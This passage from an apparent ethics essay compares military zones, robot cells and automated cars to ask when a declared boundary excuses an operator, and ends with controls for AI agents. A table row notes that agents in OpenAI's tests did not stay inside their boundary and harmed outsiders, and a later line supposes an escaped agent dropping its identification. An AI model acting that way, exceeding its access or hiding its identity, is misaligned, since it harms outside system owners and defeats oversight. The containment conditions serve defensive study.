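A more serious defence of the operator is that looking can be dangerous. The philosopher Asa Kasher, who helped write the Israeli army's first code of ethics, makes this argument with Amos Yadlin, a general who headed its military intelligence.

Kasher (2009), in *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War*, imagines a building that contains both militants and their harmless neighbours. The army has already tried to separate them with leaflets, phone calls, loudspeakers and non-lethal weapons. It can now fire at the building, which will probably harm some neighbours, or send soldiers in to separate them, which will put the soldiers in greater danger. Kasher believes the state must not send soldiers in if it does not effectively control the territory. A soldier, who in Israel is often a conscript, is entitled to ask why the state is putting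 him in more danger to protect a militant's neighbour, and Kasher knows of no convincing answer. He ranks a state's duty to its own citizens highest and its duty to foreigners outside its control far lower. Its duty to soldiers in combat falls between its duties to people under its control and to those outside it.

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, add that civilians can usually protect themselves by leaving for a while or taking cover, whereas soldiers face mines, tunnels and deliberate fire. They also object to the philosopher Michael Walzer's demand that soldiers accept "some risk" to spare civilians, because a large force needs a common standard and each commander would interpret "some risk" differently. Once the army has warned the neighbours thoroughly and most have gone, Kasher and Yadlin consider it too risky for soldiers to separate those who remain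 from the fighters.

*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* quotes Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who want an army to fight among foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". They ask readers to imagine that Hezbollah has captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. They argue that Israeli soldiers retaking it would accept some danger to spare the residents, so they should accept as much to spare foreigners. Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that Israel is responsible for a place it controls. Margalit and Walzer answered that Israel would no longer control Manara if Hezbollah had captured it, which is why its soldiers would have to attack.

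Margalit and Walzer also argue in their reply that, because some civilians in Vietnam stayed despite repeated warnings, an army must try to find out whether people have actually left, even though doing so will probably put soldiers at risk. In a later exchange, they clarified that their principle concerns harm inflicted by a state's soldiers and does not require the state to give foreigners everything it gives its own citizens, such as health care.

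This seems to me the decisive distinction

 in the debate, because special duties normally justify favouring one's own people when giving help, and are much weaker grounds for harming others. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not run over somebody else's on the way to the hospital. Kasher and Yadlin are on firmer ground when they complain that "some risk" is vague, since Margalit and Walzer never say how much is enough.

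The legal philosopher David Luban gives a third answer. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, summarise it as treating the lives of soldiers and civilians as equally valuable. Suppose that searching Kasher's building would lead to an average of 0.5 soldier deaths and save three neighbours. Luban's principle favours the search, which Kasher's forbids. If two soldiers would die and one neighbour would be saved, Luban's principle favours staying outside. McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, adds the restriction that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause cannot be entitled to kill extra civilians for their own safety. This restrains few armies in practice, since nearly all believe their cause is just.

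None of these writers accepts the excuse. Kasher permits harm to neighbours during an attack on known militants, but he holds that civilians who are not near any fighters must never be attacked. He and Yadlin also require attackers to try to reduce civilian harm even when an attack is proportionate. Their arguments do not support an order to shoot every adult who crosses a line.

Their argument is also much weaker when a machine does the looking. Kasher's soldier objects to risking his life, but a drone pilot who watches a cyclist for another minute usually loses only some battery charge. Sometimes the delay does endanger troops elsewhere, and then the soldier's objection applies. A company that leaves out a sensor or a fraud check normally saves only money, so it cannot use the soldier's argument.

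### Shaw on war and Hansson on imposing risk

The sociologist Martin Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, argues that Western armies routinely moved danger from their own troops to others. They bombed from high altitude, left much of the ground fighting to local allies, and managed news coverage of the civilians they killed. By his figures, enemy action killed no NATO troops in the 1999 Kosovo war, while NATO killed about 500 civilians. In the first three months of the war in Afghanistan, the enemy killed one American official, and American bombs killed at least 1,000 civilians.

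Nobody intended those deaths, but planners knew that bombing from a safe height would cause such accidents, so Shaw calls the transfer of risk to civilians "deliberate and systematic". He also criticises Walzer's older requirement that soldiers take "due care", which he thinks lets armies decide how much care is due. Shaw notes in *war and peace* that the Israeli social scientist Yagil Levy has since applied the theory to Gaza.

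The ratios alone cannot prove that risk was transferred, because a ground invasion of Kosovo might have killed more civilians than the bombing did. Shaw also accepts that these wars killed far fewer civilians than Vietnam or the Second World War. His case is strongest where an army could have used a method safer for civilians but rejected it because of the danger to its own troops. A declared zone can make the same choice harder to notice, because the deaths then look like the result of the victims' failure to leave.

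Shaw's question about who carries the risk arises in peacetime too. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects to the usual method of adding up expected harm regardless of who suffers it. In one example, a factory can send a repairman to fix a gas leak, which gives him a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first option and ten for the second. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

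Hansson starts by presuming that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then looks for exceptions. Allowing any risk that is outweighed by its total benefits would let one person suffer for another's benefit. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would ban almost all driving. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto over everyone else's driving. He provisionally allows a risk only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

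Automated taxis could pass this test if they make the streets safer for pedestrians as well as passengers. An allowlist that delays payments to new suppliers might pass if the company covers their interest. A farmer who loses his field to mines and receives nothing gets no share of the benefit, unless the mines also protect him. The test is harder to use between enemies, who share no system of risks and benefits. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly all military action near foreign civilians, including self-defence. But it does explain why an announcement is not enough, because telling people about a danger gives them neither a choice nor anything in return.

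### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. Its entries describe the usual situation, and most have exceptions.

| Case | Is it empty? | Do people know the boundary? | Can they stay out? | What does the operator presume? | Who pays for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory robot | Nearly always | Yes | Yes, except technicians | Someone inside needs protection | The worker, and usually the employer |
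| Drone over controlled ground | Of outsiders, if the operator checks | Yes | Usually | Everyone below has consented | The person hit, with the operator responsible |
| Waymo's service area | No | They don't need to | They don't need to | Any road user may appear | The injured person and Waymo |
| Autopilot's limits in the manual | No | Drivers may, bystanders don't | Bystanders can't | The driver is watching | The victim, the driver and sometimes Tesla |
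| Uber's test route in Tempe | No | Partly | At the cost of a detour | Nobody crosses mid-block | Herzberg, then the safety driver and Uber |
| Free-fire zones in Vietnam | Seldom | Partly | Often not | Hostility, in practice | Villagers |
| Kherson's red zone | No | Partly, and it spreads | Many can't | Anything moving is a target | Residents |
| Korean DMZ | Almost | Yes | Yes, except some defectors | Hostility, in the gun's software | The intruder |
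| Gaza's yellow line | No | Partly, and it moves | Often not | Hostility under the order some soldiers described | Palestinians |
| Mines behind a guarded fence | Nearly, while guarded | Yes, while the signs last | Yes, but farmers lose land | Nothing, since mines can't distinguish | The victim |
| OpenAI's agent tests | It should have been | Only OpenAI did | No | Agents will stay inside | Hugging Face, its customers and possibly OpenAI |

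The first question does not decide the fourth. The Korean DMZ is almost as empty as a robot cell, yet designers made the robot stop for an intruder and made the DMZ gun treat the intruder as an enemy. Part of the reason is that North Korea does send soldiers into the DMZ. Another part is that an employer whose robot kills a trained worker loses that worker and may be prosecuted, while an army may lose nothing if its gun kills a defector.

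Of the cases compared, Waymo's zone has the most people in it, and its safety record is one of the best. Its cars can work among people because the company never assumed that people would be absent. Uber drew a similar boundary around its test routes but did not fully prepare its software for the people inside it.

### Does a boundary weaken the incentive to look?

A declared boundary must excuse the operator in one respect, because recognition prevents fewer harms when the machine meets fewer people. In the invented example from the start, a machine without recognition would harm all 1,000 people it met in the open, and a recognition system with a 1% error rate would prevent 990 of those harms. Inside a zone with ten people, the same system would prevent only 9.9, a hundredth as many.

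A boundary makes a recognition system less valuable, and an operator who doesn't pay the full cost of harms may then find the system not worth running. Suppose that each harm costs $1 million and the system costs $5 million a year. An operator who pays for every harm will keep the system even inside the zone, because it saves $9.9 million a year. An operator who pays only a third of the cost saves $3.3 million, so switching the system off is cheaper. Nearly ten people a year then suffer harms that were worth preventing, even if injuries are treated only as expenses.

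In several cases, recognition improved alongside a boundary. Waymo developed its sensors while its service area grew. Robot makers added scanners so that they could remove fences. Anthropic built stronger classifiers before it opened a Mythos-class model to the public. All of these companies wanted to work outside the old boundary and needed better recognition to do so. An operator that is content with its boundary has less reason to improve recognition.

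In other cases the operator made less effort to see who was there, as with Uber's neglect of jaywalkers and the unobserved fire in Vietnam. The same happened more slowly in the car industry. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls the industry's old slogan, "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", which drew attention away from vehicles and the harm their design could do. Kherson differs because the drone pilots could still recognise people and misused that ability. As *Unsafe at any AUC* puts it, "reliability is not safety", and an operator also needs a reason to use recognition to spare people.

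Companies and armies choose their own boundaries, so these cases cannot show that a boundary caused anybody to stop looking. Better evidence comes from research on risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully after a safety improvement. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which help a driver keep control while braking hard. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

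A separate analysis had predicted that antilock brakes would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15%. In the experiment, drivers with antilock brakes crashed about as often as drivers without them, though the kinds of crash differed. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes, and concluded that less careful driving cancelled the benefit. This evidence is unusually strong because cars were assigned at random, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer ones, but the experiment covered only one job, one city and one device.

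Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) also studied airbags in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*. Most earlier tests had found compensation but relied on aggregate figures, which cannot show how individual drivers respond. According to Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again*, the Purdue University research used five years of accident data from Washington State and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes reduced accidents or injuries. But the drivers were not randomly assigned these devices. Hoy et al. (2023) distinguish a safety device's effect on driving from the question of who buys it, since people who expect more danger may want the device more.

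Partial automation seems to have a similar effect on attention. In an experiment reported in Streetsblog's *Study* (2020), drivers were about as careful as usual at first. Over time they began to look away, check their phones or take a hand off the wheel, and those using a "pilot assist" system became more than twice as likely to disengage.

People do not always compensate for a safety measure, however. The Flemish research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) concluded only that compensation sometimes offsets the intended benefit, and other reviewers consider the evidence for large offsets weak. A review by Hedlund, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found that compensation depends on whether people notice the measure, think it affects them and have a motive to change their behaviour, and on how much control they have.

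An operator who draws a zone will often meet all four conditions. The operator knows the boundary is there, expects it to help, saves money by looking less, and decides which sensors to use. But almost all of this research concerns people who risk their own safety, such as taxi drivers who may be hurt if they brake late. An operator who removes a sensor from a distant machine won't be hurt in a crash, which could make compensation worse among operators. Companies also have engineers, insurers and regulators who may catch the change, so the size of the effect in Munich is weak evidence of its size in a company.

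### Seven conditions for a fair boundary

The failures in the excuse suggest what an operator should have to do before relying on a boundary.

The operator should verify that the zone is empty shortly before the machine starts, as Margalit and Walzer ask of armies, and keep checking while it runs. Having issued a warning or consulted an old map does not establish that nobody is there. The boundary should also be visible to the people who need to avoid it. Robbins mentions cyclists who come across an automated car and do not know how to act around it. They would need to know what the car can detect as well as where it may go.

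People need a tolerable way to leave. In July 2024 the ICRC reported that residents of Gaza City had been told to move south, to overcrowded areas that were short of essential services and where fighting continued. An operator who wants people to leave should make sure they have a safe place to go and help those who cannot get there alone.

The machine should keep some recognition, because every count will sometimes be wrong. This recognition can be simple, as the scanners on unfenced robots show. The operator should also count intrusions, including harmless ones. A record of jaywalkers on Uber's test routes could have corrected the designers' assumption.

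A boundary should expire on a fixed date unless the operator repeats the checks. Otherwise a temporary closure can become permanent because nobody ends it. The operator should also compensate both people hurt inside the boundary and those who lose something by staying out. Paying for a detour or a lost harvest discourages the operator from closing more ground than necessary, and comes closer to meeting Hansson's requirement that the people who bear a risk share in its benefits.

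For an AI agent, "inside" the boundary means whatever the agent can reach with its tools and logins. The bystanders are the owners of other systems and the people whose data those systems hold.

| Condition | For an AI agent | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified emptiness | Test what the agent can reach before each new use, and remove access to systems whose owners have not agreed | The company deploying it, or the developer during tests |
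| Visible marking | Identify the agent and its operator in every request to an outside system, with an emergency contact | The developer builds this in; the deploying company supplies the details |
| A bearable way out | Let outsiders refuse the agent and deal with a person at no extra cost | The deploying company |
| Remaining recognition | Stop the agent when it meets an unfamiliar login, payee or kind of data | The developer supplies the checks; the deploying company keeps them on |
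| Counting intrusions | Record every attempt to cross the boundary where the agent cannot alter the record, and tell any outsider affected | The cloud provider keeps the record; the deploying company reports |
| An expiry date | Cancel logins after a set period, or when the model or its tools change | The service that issues the logins |
| Compensation | Pay outsiders' investigation costs and losses without waiting for a lawsuit | The deploying company, which can recover a share from the developer if the model was at fault |

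Checking for emptiness is harder here than in a field, so the deploying company would need an allowlist of connections it has checked. Marking can also fail, because an escaped agent may drop its identification. The network, rather than the agent, therefore has to attach the label.

Economic theory gives some support for dividing the work between developer and deployer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which one company builds a general-purpose system, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator can set minimum safety levels for either. In the model, weak rules can make the final product less safe, but suitable standards for both companies can make it safer without reducing performance. The model is simplified and does not measure real companies, but it is a reason to be wary of a rule that puts all seven duties on the developer, or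 all of them on its customers.

### The cost of delay

Conditions like these take time to meet, and delaying a good system can lead to deaths. Waymo's published figures imply that its cars have about 20 fewer crashes involving death or serious injury per 100 million miles than human drivers. A rule that left those miles to human drivers would therefore result in about 20 more such crashes. Those victims would be hard to identify, so a regulator could easily overlook them.

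The objection is a good reason to avoid unnecessary checks, but most of the seven conditions need not delay a launch. An operator can count intrusions, renew permissions and pay compensation while the system is running. It needs to verify that a zone is empty only if safety depends on that. Waymo's cars are already designed to operate around pedestrians, so requiring the company to clear the streets would be pointless. An operator whose machine cannot detect people has more to prove before it starts and less reason to assume that the machine will save lives.

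Where a check does make a system less useful, the operator can measure the loss. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance in conditions as close as possible to real use, then looking for ways to make the safer design perform better. A limited release, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, can provide such measurements while some people already benefit.

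Operators have less time for checks and testing in an emergency. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot spend a week surveying the sky, and a hospital in an epidemic may reasonably use a diagnostic program before anyone has finished testing it. In such cases, permission to use the machine should be short-term, and the operator should still record mistakes. The operator should also compensate anyone injured, because urgency may justify exposing people to a risk they did not choose but does not justify making them bear the losses.
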